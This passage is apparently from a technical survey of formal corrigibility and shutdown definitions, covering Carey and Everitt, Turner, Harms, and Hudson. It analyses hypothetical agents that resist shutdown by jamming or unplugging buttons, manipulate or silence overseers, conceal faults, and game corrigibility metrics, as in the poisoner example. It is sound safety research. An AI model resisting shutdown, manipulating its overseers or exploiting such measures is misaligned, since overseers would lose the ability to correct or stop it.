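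A designer could penalise the agent for moving the variable, but Carey notes that this creates a control incentive, because the variable then affects the agent's score and the agent has a reason to hold it near its baseline. If the variable is the overseer's instruction, the agent has a reason to cancel out any change that its own work would cause. For example, the agent's work might alarm an overseer who would have stayed silent under the baseline, and the agent would then have a reason to keep the overseer silent.

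Whether a system has a control incentive can also depend on which part of it the modeller treats as the agent. Carey describes a Q-learner, which estimates the long-run value of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole learner as an agent pursuing reward, it has a control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the modeller treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the future state becomes a side effect, even though the machine behaves identically.

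### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt therefore define their version of corrigibility by what the agent does and what follows from it. Their shutdown problem has the chain

first decision → H → second decision → S → U_O

where H is the overseer's request and S is whether the agent runs. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U_O is the overseer's own utility, which Soares and colleagues left out of their model. An agent is **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

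- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If a request is set from outside, the agent always shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the overseer requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that shutdown would give them a higher expected U_O than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** E[U_O | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the overseer no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

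Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over a power grid, so that letting it run is worth −5 to the overseer and shutting it down is worth −10. The agent would obey a shutdown request, but a vigilant overseer has no reason to make one and still loses 5.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the overseer's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever the overseer should expect continuing to be worse than shutdown, vigilance ensures that the overseer requests shutdown, and obedience ensures that shutdown follows. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good in expectation. The overseer's expected utility is therefore at least what shutdown would have given, which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

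Carey and Everitt illustrate the conditions with a chatbot whose user is equally likely to like or dislike talking to it. Running is worth 1 if the user likes it and −1 if they don't, and manipulation reverses the user's request. A chatbot that leaves the user alone and obeys is worth 1/2 on average. One that manipulates the user and obeys is worth −1/2. One that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask is again worth 1/2, because the two reversals cancel. Carey and Everitt call this last chatbot shutdown aligned, since it shuts down when it should, but it isn't instructable.

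Even an instructable agent can manipulate people in other ways. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer need not shut the agent down, because the cure and the manipulation together are still better than shutdown.

Carey and Everitt also argue that such an agent cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. This seems too strong, because vigilance depends on the information the overseer has. Suppose a hidden fault occurs in 10% of runs. Running is worth 1 without the fault and −5 with it, while shutdown is always worth 0. An overseer who can see the fault requests shutdown in those runs and averages 0.9. If the agent conceals the fault, the overseer expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from every run, and so counts as vigilant without ever requesting shutdown. The agent still meets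 all three conditions, although concealing the fault has reduced the overseer's expected value by 0.5.

### Obeying only the requests that come

Carey and Everitt also define a weak form of instructability. It keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with

P(H = 0 and S ≠ 0) = 0

so the agent only has to obey requests that actually occur.

Suppose a warning light comes on in 10% of runs. Running is worth −1 to the overseer when the light is on and 1 when it is off, and shutdown is worth 0. The overseer requests shutdown exactly when the light is on. The agent can see the light too. It obeys any request made when the light is on and would ignore any request made when it is off.

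This agent is weakly instructable because it has never ignored a request and never will as long as the overseer keeps to this habit. But do(H = 0) sets a request in every run, including the 90% in which the light is off, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) is only 0.1. The overseer still averages 0.9, since the argument for a net benefit depends only on the requests that occur. The difference between weak and strong instructability matters when the overseer wants to stop the agent for a reason that the light doesn't register. Carey and Everitt require the strong form because overseers may change their minds.

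The intervention in the definition covers only what happens after the request. An agent fails obedience if it cuts the wire between the request and its off switch, but it can still pass if it talks the overseer out of making the request. The definition therefore relies on vigilance to protect everything before the request.

### What each indifference design needs

Carey and Everitt prove when the two indifference designs produce instructable agents. In both proofs, U_S is −k if the agent keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, and the designer may choose k.

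| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Assumed for every policy whose first decision maximises expected U_N given no request | Assumed for every optimal policy once k is large enough |
| Ability to obey | After every such first decision, the agent can still obey the requests that occur | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Chance of a request | Under every policy, a request and its absence both have positive probability | No condition |
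| Caution | Every possible policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious once k is large enough |
| Result for a suitable k | Weakly instructable | Fully instructable |

The second row reflects the problem of successors. In the construction example, once an agent has built machines that ignore the button, it can no longer bring about S = 0, because S includes the machines. An agent with utility indifference may build those machines to gain 0.01, so the proposition has to assume that no attractive first decision leads to such a state. With causal indifference, the disobedient machines score 100 − k and the obedient ones 99.99, so the agent prefers the obedient ones for any k above 0.01.

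Utility indifference needs the condition on the chance of a request because its correction function averages over cases with and without a request. The condition excludes any agent that can make a request impossible, even though making a request impossible is one of the behaviours designers would most like to prevent.

The warning light example shows why the results differ in strength. A request with the light off has probability zero, so a utility-indifferent agent loses nothing in expectation by planning to ignore it. Under do(H = 0), the same plan lowers a causally indifferent agent's score by 0.9k. In practice, the difference may be smaller than the propositions imply. Soares and colleagues' agent chooses its best second action separately for every observation, including those it never expects, so it would obey here too.

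The propositions help least with the first row. Both assume that an agent indifferent to the request will keep its overseer vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption and don't derive it from either design. A side effect on the overseer is enough to make it false.

The last line of Carey and Everitt's pseudocode for utility indifference needs correcting before it is implemented. It gives the agent a utility of U_N + f after a shutdown request, but their text specifies U_S + f. Because f is constant by that point, an agent built from the printed line would keep maximising U_N after being told to stop. Carey's thesis reprints the line unchanged.

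### One diagram for two designs

Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference and causal indifference with the same diagram. They cut the path from the agent's first decision to the request and put an imagined request in its place. According to the caption, the imagined request is always H = 1 under utility indifference, while causal indifference gives weight to both values of H. Carey and Everitt conclude that neither agent has an incentive to control the request.

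The diagram fits causal indifference, which intervenes on the request. But the algorithm for utility indifference uses E[U_N | H = 1], a conditional expectation, and cutting an arrow does not represent conditioning. In the coin toss, the diagram gives 5 for both the arm and watching, because an imagined absence of a press is no evidence about the coin. The algorithm gives 10 for the arm.

Applying the definition of a control incentive directly to this agent confirms the mismatch. After building the arm, the agent gets 10 on heads and compensation of 10 on tails, so it expects 10. If the button instead took the position it would have had with the agent only watching, and everything else stayed the same, the button would stay up, tails would earn 0, and the agent would expect 5. Because the two expectations differ, the utility-indifferent agent does have an instrumental control incentive on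 the press.

The two calculations agree if nothing besides the agent's own decision influences both the request and U_N, as when the request depends on a die roll. This condition fails if the overseer watches how the task is going, because the state of the task then affects both. The diagram is therefore accurate for utility indifference mainly when requests carry no information about the agent's performance.

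### When manipulation is a side effect

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 avoids this complication. In this example, mentioned earlier, a causally indifferent agent and a utility-indifferent agent both manipulate the overseer and then obey. The overseer wants a shutdown in half of all runs. Without manipulation, they ask for it in exactly those runs, but if the agent manipulates them, they fail to ask half the time. Manipulation earns the agent a bonus γ, which can be any positive number, whenever there is no request, even if the agent then shuts down.

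Carey and Everitt give the overseer's expected utility under manipulation as −1/4. The equations printed in Carey's thesis don't produce this figure, apparently because two symbols have changed places in the formula for the request and two numbers in the formula for the overseer's utility. Changing them back makes running worth 1 to an overseer who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't, with shutdown worth 0. An agent that manipulates and then obeys produces these outcomes:

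| What the overseer wants | Probability | Request | Overseer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent to run | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Shutdown, and they ask for it | 1/4 | shut down | 0 |
| Shutdown, but they fail to ask | 1/4 | none | −3 |

The average is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. Without manipulation, it would be 1/2.

Under both designs, the agent manipulates the overseer. The agent's task is worth 1 if it runs, so its expected U_N without a request is 1 if it leaves the overseer alone and 1 + γ if it manipulates. Conditioning and intervening give the same values here because what the overseer wants has no effect on the agent's own reward. Under causal indifference, the agent also expects to obey a request after either choice, so the shutdown half of its score doesn't change. Manipulation therefore scores higher for any positive bonus γ.

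Neither design rewards the agent for silencing the overseer, and both remove an incentive to manipulate the overseer. Suppose that, when there is no request, manipulation reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 instead of earning a bonus. An ordinary agent that earns 1 for running and nothing for shutting down would still manipulate, because doing so raises its chance of running from 1/2 to 3/4 and its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. An indifferent agent would leave the overseer alone, since it scores 0.9 if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't. Indifference protects the overseer from manipulation that benefits the agent only by making a request less likely, but not from manipulation that benefits the agent in some other way.

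Such cases may be common. A system that earns good ratings by flattering people might also make its overseer less inclined to question its work, without gaining anything from that effect.

A definition based on intent would not catch this agent either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility, which a control incentive also requires. Carey describes the underlying test as whether the agent would choose differently if the effect were guaranteed anyway. If the same silences were guaranteed, this agent would still manipulate, because otherwise it would lose γ. By this test, it doesn't intend to silence anybody. It does have an impact incentive on the request, since every optimal policy changes what the overseer asks for in a quarter of all runs.

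### Making vigilance a constraint

Carey and Everitt's algorithm, constrained optimisation, lets the agent maximise any given reward using only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. These three constraints define instructability, so any policy the algorithm outputs is instructable.

In Example 25, an agent that manipulates the overseer and then runs whenever no request comes leaves the overseer non-vigilant in a quarter of all runs. The constraints forbid this policy, however large γ is. The constraints still allow the agent to manipulate the overseer and then shut down in every run, because continuing can't be worse than shutdown if the agent never continues. With the same reward as before, the agent earns 0.75γ by manipulating and shutting down, and 0.5 by leaving the overseer alone and obeying. If γ is below 2/3, the agent leaves the overseer alone, and the overseer averages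 1/2. If γ is larger, the agent manipulates the overseer and does no work, and the overseer averages 0, the least the definition guarantees.

The agent no longer needs a correction function, so it has no reason to manage the news. If it builds the arm, it earns 10 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of 5, the same as watching. However, the agent again has a control incentive on the request. Suppose an anxious overseer would stop the agent in 10% of runs where continuing would be better for both of them. The agent loses reward in those runs, so it has a reason to talk the overseer out of stopping it. Vigilance allows this because it only forbids suppressing requests that the overseer needs to make. D2 does not allow it, because the agent would give up some reward to prevent a press.

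The greater difficulty is that vigilance and caution both depend on U_O. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write down the overseer's true utility could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button, which is there in case they get the utility wrong. Suppose the agent in Example 25 believes that running is always worth 1 to the overseer. Under that belief, the overseer never needs to request shutdown, so they count as vigilant whatever the agent does to them. Manipulation then satisfies every constraint, and the agent gains γ.

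Carey and Everitt hope designers can approximate the constraints without knowing U_O. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or designers could train the agent to explain its consequences and use interpretability tools to check for lies. To support caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. Getting an agent to supply the information a vigilant overseer needs is still on Carey's list of problems for future work.

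The definition requires vigilance with probability 1, which none of these methods is likely to achieve. An overseer who misses one necessary shutdown in a million is not vigilant. If every useful plan carries some risk of a missed shutdown, an agent that takes the constraint literally may have to shut down in every run. A designer who wants useful work from the agent has to accept some of that risk, and the guarantee of a net benefit then depends on how much harm the agent can do when the overseer misses a shutdown.

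## Definitions that quantify over what the overseer might want or do

Carey and Everitt define vigilance and caution in terms of the overseer's true utility, which designers rarely know. To avoid committing to one utility, a designer can consider how the agent would respond to many possible overseers with different wishes or instructions. The designer then has to combine these responses by taking the best case, requiring a condition to hold in every case, or averaging.

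### Counting the corrections that get through

Alexander Turner takes the best case in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). An overseer and an agent share an environment, each following a policy, and a fixed rule determines how their actions change those policies. Typing at a terminal, for example, might install a new policy in the agent. Turner scores the agent's current policy by

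max_p I(overseer's policy now; agent's policy at a later time n)

p is a probability distribution over the policies that the overseer can think of and carry out. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Here it equals the entropy of the agent's later policy minus the entropy that remains once we know the overseer's policy.

Suppose the overseer can ask for one of two new policies, "left" or "right". If the agent adopts whichever one the overseer asks for, and the two requests are equally likely, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If the agent ignores the overseer, its later policy is the same either way and the score is 0. If it always adopts the opposite of what the overseer asks for, the score is again 1 bit, because the request still determines which policy it adopts. An agent that complies 90% of the time scores about 0.53 bits,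 and so does one that complies 10% of the time.

Because it takes a maximum, this definition measures what the overseer could do, regardless of what they usually do. An overseer who asks for "right" only once in a hundred runs transmits about 0.08 bits to an obedient agent. The agent still scores 1, so having an overseer who is mostly content doesn't lower its score.

Turner compares policies instead of actions because an agent's actions can change in response to the overseer's without anyone having corrected the agent. For example, an agent that jumps left whenever the overseer jumps left is following one fixed policy of imitation.

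The measure catches some kinds of interference. An agent that disables its overseer before any correction scores 0. Turner gives a toy example in which an overseer and an agent choose the colour of a room, and the agent can persuade, manipulate or force. Persuasion sways an overseer who merely attempts a colour but not one who is determined to have it. Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the score is a maximum over overseer policies, including determined ones. Manipulation at strength x has probability x of overriding the overseer and blocking any reprogramming. If the overseer's only possible action is to install one of two new policies, once, manipulation at strength 0.3 lowers the score from 1 bit to 0.7 bits.

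Other kinds of interference don't affect the score. Turner gives the example of an agent that kills the overseer just before adopting the policy the overseer had asked for. The agent still adopts the policy, so its score is high. An agent can also score well by steering the overseer towards changes that apply only in situations that will never come up, unless the overseer has enough options to make other changes.

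### What the maximum lets through

Tailcalled, who proposed intervening on the wish to press the button, pointed out that the maximum may depend on policies nobody would follow. An agent could offer complete obedience to anyone who first enters its torture chamber. It could also lock the overseer in a box with a computer that controls the agent completely but needs a password. Typing the right password is one possible policy, so the overseer's measured influence is enormous. Turner restricts the maximum to policies the overseer is mentally capable of following, which is meant to exclude this case, but Tailcalled doubted that anyone could define that limit.

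Tailcalled also considered what an agent would do if it tried to maximise the measure. A consequential correction might stop it from finding further ways to be corrected, so it would prefer to accept changes to its behaviour in situations that never arise, or to respond only to overseers who don't exist.

Another commenter objected that the measure counts options regardless of whether they are good. Suppose there are 10^30 good policies and 10^50 bad ones. An agent that lets its overseer pick any bad policy but no good one scores about 166 bits, while an agent that offers every good policy but no bad one scores about 100. The commenter suggested weighting changes by how much people might want them, and replacing the set of accessible policies with a cost for finding and switching to each one. The cost would address the torture chamber example and the weighting would address the bad policies,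 but the weighting reintroduces the overseer's utility, which the original measure did not need.

Turner replied that the post proposes a measure, not a solution, and describes the measure as unsafe for a capable AI to optimise. This answers the objections about bad incentives but not the one about 10^50 bad policies, which applies even when the measure is only used to compare two agents.

### Fixed preferences and every possible correction

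In the room-colouring example, nearly every reward that depends only on the state of the room leads the agent to force one colour, which gives it the lowest possible score. Turner had explained why in an earlier post, *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. "VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms describe agents that maximise expected utility. Turner asks whether an agent with one fixed ranking of final states could accept every correction people might want to make. *Corrigibility Transformation* likewise treats corrigibility as a property of a goal, calling a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

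The agent in Turner's example is rewarded only for which of three places, A, B or C, it is in at the tenth and last step. At the start it may disable correction, which leaves it free to go to any of the three. If it doesn't, people install a new policy that takes it to A. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to that policy if allowing the correction is among its best options, and strictly corrigible if disabling correction is never among them.

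If the reward depends only on the place, an agent that disables correction can still go to A, so it does at least as well as an agent that accepts the correction, and strict corrigibility is impossible. Weak corrigibility requires A to have the highest reward, or to tie for it. If people might instead want to send the agent to B or C, all three places must have equal reward, which leaves the agent with no goal. If the three rewards differ, A has the highest in only a third of the ways of assigning them, and with a hundred places the figure would be 1%.

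The designer could choose a reward that ranks every outcome in which people have corrected the agent above every outcome in which they haven't. The agent then never disables correction. But if people would leave it alone by default and it can manipulate them into correcting it, it will do so, because its ranking of final states doesn't change with the environment. A fixed shutdown payoff creates the same dilemma, but with shutdown as the only possible correction.

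A commenter thought the title should be bolder and state that corrigibility is never coherent in this sense except in trivial cases. Turner answered that the proof covered only this environment. The example also assumes that people install the same policy whatever the agent has done. If the correction depended on what they saw, the agent would have less reason to avoid correction and more reason to steer people towards a correction that suited it.

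Turner suggests that only methods in the utility-indifference family seem to let a corrigible policy be optimal. These methods avoid the argument because their correction terms depend on what the agent could otherwise have achieved, so the same final state can be worth different amounts in different environments.

### At least as well off, whatever the goal

Turner had proposed a different test in 2020, which requires something of every case. An agent is **non-obstructive** for a set of goals if, for each goal P in the set,

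value of P with the agent on ≥ value of P with the agent off

where the overseer pursues P as well as they can in both cases. Turner illustrates this with a small game. With the agent off, a person can choose donuts or dogs. With it on, the agent chooses, and it can also produce pancakes. If it always produces pancakes, it obstructs anybody who likes donuts or dogs better. If it always produces donuts, it obstructs dog lovers. A fixed choice always obstructs somebody, so an agent that obstructs nobody has to let the person's own actions affect the result.

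Turner argued that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. An agent can be non-obstructive without being corrigible, and vice versa. For example, an agent that hides, later destroys itself and replaces the little energy it has used obstructs nobody, even though nobody can correct it. An agent may also accept every correction but obstruct everybody because it acts too fast for anyone to make one. Michael Dennis nevertheless suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and Carey and Everitt set out to test this conjecture.

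One version of non-obstruction represents a change in the overseer's mind as two interventions in a causal model. One replaces the overseer's utility function, and the other replaces how the overseer decides whether to request shutdown. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each one, the overseer's expected utility is at least what shutdown would have given.

If every change to the overseer were allowed, even a well-behaved agent would fail. For example, the chatbot whose user is equally likely to like or dislike talking to it might leave the user alone and obey. If the user's tastes were reversed but their behaviour stayed the same, they would ask for shutdown exactly when they would enjoy a conversation. The obedient chatbot would then run only when it was unwelcome and average −1/2, compared with 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only **vigilance-preserving**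 changes. An overseer is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they have reason to, and in every case where they were vigilant before the change, they must remain vigilant after it.

### Obedience and vigilance again

According to Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14, a policy obstructs nobody under any vigilance-preserving change if and only if it is obedient and keeps the overseer vigilant.

One direction follows quickly from the paper's earlier results. The change preserves vigilance by assumption. It can't affect obedience, which concerns what happens under do(H = 0), because that intervention sets the request regardless of how the overseer would have decided. (The printed proof ends this step with a probability of 0, but obedience requires 1.) An obedient agent with a vigilant overseer does at least as well as shutdown, so it obstructs no overseer in the permitted range.

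To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct an overseer whom a faulty agent would obstruct. If vigilance sometimes fails, they add a large penalty for running whenever the overseer had reason to request shutdown. If obedience fails, they pick a situation in which the agent would ignore a request, have the overseer make that request, and penalise the agent for running after a request. Both constructions preserve vigilance, and the penalty can be as large as the proof requires.

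Suppose an agent gains its overseer 1 unit per run but would ignore a request in a situation that arises once in a million runs. For an overseer who makes that request and values being ignored at −2 million, the average value per run is about 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than shutdown. The definition needs such strict conditions because "every overseer" includes people with unlimited stakes in exactly the case where the agent fails. A designer who could bound those stakes could accept a small rate of failure, but would then need to know something about the overseer's values.

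The chatbot example also shows why an agent that already does what its overseer wants may still be obstructive. The version that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask is worth as much on average as the obedient one. Suppose the user makes the same requests but comes to care only about being obeyed, so that obedience is worth 1 and disobedience −1. The obedient chatbot would score 1, but the manipulative one disobeys every request and scores −1. Forcing the manipulative chatbot to shut down in every run would match the user's request half the time, for an average of 0. Since this is better than −1, the manipulative chatbot obstructs this user.

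Carey and Everitt find the same weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to learn and serve a person's preferences. In their example, the person prefers one of three options, and the agent can gain a little by manipulating the person, which shifts the option they report. An agent that knows the direction of the shift can decode the report and score more than 2/3. If the person responds to manipulation differently than the agent expected, the agent scores −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate the person scores 2/3 in both cases. Here the range covers how people behave, while their values stay the same.

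### What non-obstruction leaves out

Theorem 14 does not cover caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable. The agent that took over a power grid left its overseer with −5 if it ran and −10 if it shut down. It meets Carey and Everitt's definition because −5 is better than −10, although both values are measured in a world that the agent has already changed. It would fail Turner's original comparison if the overseer would have had 0 without ever switching it on.

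An agent can conceal a fault and still pass under either comparison. The agent that hid a fault from its vigilant overseer cut their average from 0.9 to 0.4, but 0.4 is still above 0, so the definition does not count the agent as obstructing anyone.

The requirement to do well by every goal can favour concealment, as one critic of Turner's proposal argued. Suppose overseers don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and their present plan achieves 100% of what is possible for Q and 40% for P. The agent knows a plan that would achieve 99% for Q and 90% for P. Nearly anyone in doubt would want to hear about it. But if the agent tells them, an overseer whose goal is Q ends up 1% worse off than with the agent switched off, so the agent has to withhold the plan. The critic and Turner agreed that a small margin, such as requiring only 98% of the original value for each goal, would deal with the likely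 cases. It would, but the designer has to choose the margin, and a 3% loss for one goal could still rule out a large gain for all the others.

Turner's definition must also specify what people would do if the agent were off. If they would switch on another, disastrous AI, almost any behaviour counts as an improvement. If they would reboot the agent and try again, the agent is compared with a nearly identical one, which is itself compared with another, and so on until the imagined people give up. Turner meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for an agent to follow, so these cases don't defeat it, but they do make it hard to turn into a specification.

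### Averaging over random values

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI models whose one overriding goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide and correct them. One training method they suggest is reinforcement learning with a mathematical measure of corrigibility as the reward. They cite Max Harms's 2024 work for the measure, which averages over what the overseer might value.

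The calculation draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution Q. The overseer's power is then

E[v(outcome) if the overseer acts on v] − E[v(outcome) if the overseer acts on v′]

The first term measures how well things go, judged by v, when the overseer's actions express v. The second subtracts how well they would go, still judged by v, if the actions expressed someone else's values. In both terms, anything else that reveals the overseer's values, such as body language, reflects v′. If the overseer's choices make no difference, the two terms are equal and the overseer has no power.

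In Harms's example, a queen called Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time. The expected value of her dinner is 44.5. Orders based on random values would give her the average value of the three dishes, about 13.3, so her power over dinner is the difference, about 31. Perfectly reliable servants would raise her power to about 57.

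Servants who ignored her orders and read her favourite food from her face would reduce her power to 0, even if she got pizza every night. An AI that forces everyone to order pizza because it is easy to provide also reduces their power to 0, since their actions no longer depend on their values and the two terms are equal. The measure also handles contrary agents better than mutual information does. Suppose half of all overseers want "left" and half want "right", and each assigns a value of 1 to getting it and −1 to not getting it. An obedient agent then gives its overseer a power of 1, while an agent that does the opposite gives −1.

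Harms keeps Q fixed, with more weight on simpler values, because if Q were the actual distribution of the overseer's values, an agent could typically raise the score by making those values more random.

### The agent that freezes

Power alone doesn't discourage an agent from changing what the overseer values. Harms therefore defines corrigibility as

(overseer's power − power if the agent did nothing) × similarity

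The similarity is 1 if the overseer's values have the same distribution as they would have had with the agent frozen, and approaches 0 as the two distributions diverge.

This penalises benign influence too. An agent may change its overseer's values by teaching them the history of philosophy, or by protecting them from a propagandist who would otherwise have persuaded them. Over a long period, the comparison also creates a perverse incentive. If the agent froze, people would presumably replace it with another AI. If that AI would gradually change their values, the real agent has a reason to change them in the same way.

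Harms suggested comparing only the present moment. Suppose a quantum coin has a one in 10^30 chance of freezing the agent for one minute. The overseer's values are then compared with what they would be during such a minute. Nobody has time to build a replacement, and the freeze reveals nothing about whether the developers found a fault. Armstrong had used a quantum event in the shutdown wire for a similar purpose, but Armstrong's agent plans as though the unlikely event had happened. Harms's agent uses the event only as a standard of comparison for the overseer's values.

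The measure gives sensible results in a three-step shutdown problem. An agent that is almost certain the overseer wants it off doesn't shut down at the first step, because it then couldn't respond if the overseer asked for something else. It helps the overseer express a choice, waits, and shuts down when told. Harms found that with many steps the agent might refuse, because shutting down would deprive later versions of the overseer of a useful tool. Giving most of the weight to the overseer's present wishes would reduce this problem, but Harms left the details open.

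### The subtracted term

Harms later admitted that the measure has a critical flaw. It subtracts the value of an outcome, so an agent can raise its score by making that outcome worse.

Suppose half of all overseers prefer tea and half prefer coffee. Each overseer values their favourite drink at 10, the other at 0 and being poisoned at −100. The agent can serve either drink or poison the overseer, and it can read the overseer's true preference from their face as well as hear their order. We can compare an obedient agent with one that serves the order only when it differs from the overseer's true preference, and otherwise poisons the overseer.

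| | Obedient agent | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Order from v, face from v′ | 10 | −45 |
| Order and face both from v′ | 5 | −100 |
| Power | 5 | 55 |

In the first row, face and order agree half the time, so the poisoner averages −45. In the second row they always agree, so the poisoner always uses poison, and subtracting −100 adds 100 to its score. The poisoner gets the higher score by a wide margin. Real people order the drink they want, so the poisoner would poison all of them.

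This is much the same mistake as in the θ version of utility indifference, where an agent gained by making shutdown worse. Harms had noticed a milder form of the mistake when first publishing the measure. The agent gains if worlds arranged to suit one set of values are unpleasant for people with different values. For example, it could serve every cup of coffee with something that only tea drinkers hate, which would bother nobody as long as the tea drinkers ordered tea.

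The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term. The obedient agent then scores 10 and the poisoner −45. But the subtraction was there to give no credit for good outcomes that the overseer didn't control. Suppose 99% of the values in Q favour keeping an agent running and 1% favour shutting it down, and that a satisfied overseer scores 1 and a dissatisfied one −1. An obedient agent scores 1, and an agent that jams its shutdown button and always runs scores 0.98. If the jam also lets the agent work slightly better, so that running scores 1.05 under the values that favour it, the jamming agent scores about 1.03, which is more than the obedient one. With the subtraction, the jam would have scored 0. Harms had a related worry that if instructions were ambiguous and most values would have the agent accumulate power, it might do so until the overseer made their wishes clear.

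Harms also considered drawing a third set of values for the overseer's face in the second term, so that face and order would agree equally often in both terms. In the tea example, this lowers the poisoner's score to 2.5, below the obedient agent's 5. But the formula still has the minus sign, so the agent still has an incentive to spoil the coffee. Harms concluded that the formula should be discarded and kept as a warning.

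Harms had warned from the start against putting the formula at the centre of an AI's training, and preferred training on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. But Potham and Harms proposed using a formal measure as a reward before Harms admitted the flaw, and none of the researchers who had read the original work seems to have spotted it. Testing might not reveal such a flaw either. An agent that couldn't yet read faces couldn't carry out the poisoner's plan, and might look obedient until it learned to read them.

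### The button under a maximum, a universal and an average

The three definitions differ in how they classify the behaviours that caused problems for earlier designs. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to want the agent running or shut down, and presses the button only if they want a shutdown. The outcome is worth 1 if they get what they want and −1 if they don't. As before, the mechanical arm presses the button if the coin lands tails, and the overseer can't see the coin.

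| Agent | Mutual information (maximum) | Non-obstructive (every overseer) | Harms's power (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 1 bit | yes | 1 |
| Jams the button and keeps running | 0 | no | 0 |
| Shuts itself down at once | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Builds the arm, otherwise obeys | 0.32 bits | yes | 0.5 |
| Does the opposite of what the button says | 1 bit | no | −1 |

None of these definitions gives the agent a reason to manage the news. A utility-indifferent agent builds the arm because it evaluates its plan using only the runs without a press. In these definitions, the overseer's policy or values come from outside, and every run counts, whether or not it ends in a press. The arm lowers both mutual information and Harms's power because it shuts the agent down in half the runs where the overseer wanted it running, so the agent's final state depends less on the overseer's choice. Preventing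 a press lowers both scores for the same reason.

Non-obstruction permits both the button-pressing arm and an agent that shuts down immediately. Its benchmark is shutdown, so an unwanted shutdown can never leave anyone worse off than the benchmark. The definition forbids the agent from preventing a button press but not from causing one. It also sets a minimum but gives the agent no objective to maximise. A utility-indifferent agent subject to this requirement could meet it and still build the arm, because the agent's own objective would still reward managing the news.

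The choice of quantifier matters most for rare failures. An agent that obeys all but one request in a million scores almost as high on mutual information or average power as one that always obeys. Non-obstruction rejects that agent if the range of overseers includes someone for whom the one failure is bad enough. The agent that obeys only people who enter its torture chamber can get the highest possible score under a maximum, because one improbable set of overseer policies is enough. It would score close to zero under an average over realistic behaviour.

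## Valuing actions as if updates could be refused

Mutual information, non-obstruction and Harms's measure of power all compare different overseers. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) instead compares environments, including some where the overseer's updates have no effect. Hudson uses this comparison to define corrigible goals, then gives a method for turning almost any goal into one.

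The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A goal consists of a reward function and a discount factor γ. The agent's goal is part of the state, so an update moves the agent to a state with the same surroundings but a different goal. Shutdown counts as an update. An update is proper if its signal comes through a channel the designers have designated.

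A goal is **corrigible** if, for every state in which the agent holds it and every set C of such states,

best actions in the real environment = best actions if proper updates had no effect in C

In the altered environment, the overseer still sends the signals, but the agent keeps its goal in the chosen states. Everything else stays the same. The button similarly has no effect in Holtman's planning world. Hudson's definition requires the agent to act the same whichever set of states is altered, and a simple example shows why a single alteration is not enough.

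Suppose an agent can take a northern route worth 10 or a southern route worth 9. On either route, the overseer changes the agent's goal half the time, which reduces the value to 0. The agent expects 5 from the north and 4.5 from the south, so it goes north. If updates failed everywhere, it would compare 10 with 9 and still go north, so supposing that every update fails doesn't show whether the agent would avoid updates. But if updates failed only in the south, it would compare 5 with 9 and go south. The agent would change its route to escape updates, so its goal isn't corrigible.

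The definition covers what an update does to the agent but not the signal itself. An agent that cares only about its next reward and earns 1 whenever somebody presses its button would provoke presses at every opportunity. Its goal still counts as corrigible, because it would earn the same if the presses didn't update it. The goal of an agent that earns 1 for every step without a press also counts as corrigible, although that agent would block the button. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't guarantee D2 or D3.

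Like causal indifference, Hudson's definition of corrigibility rules out hurrying to finish delicate work before an announced shutdown. An agent wouldn't hurry if the shutdown had no effect, so a goal that makes it hurry isn't corrigible under this definition.

### Building the goal

Suppose an agent has a task worth 10, and its overseer presses the shutdown button in half of all runs, which makes the task worth 0. The agent can unplug the button first, which lowers its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it unplugs it, so the agent unplugs the button. Hudson's transformation changes this agent's goal in four steps.

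1. **Make the goal myopic.** The designers set γ to 0 and pay the agent, for each action, the total future reward that the original goal would lead it to expect. The agent no longer cares about the future as such, but it still gets 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for unplugging it.
2. **Let the agent refuse updates for free.** Every action now comes in a version that refuses updates, a_0, and a version that accepts them, a_1. Under the original goal, working and refusing is worth 10, so unplugging the button wastes 1.
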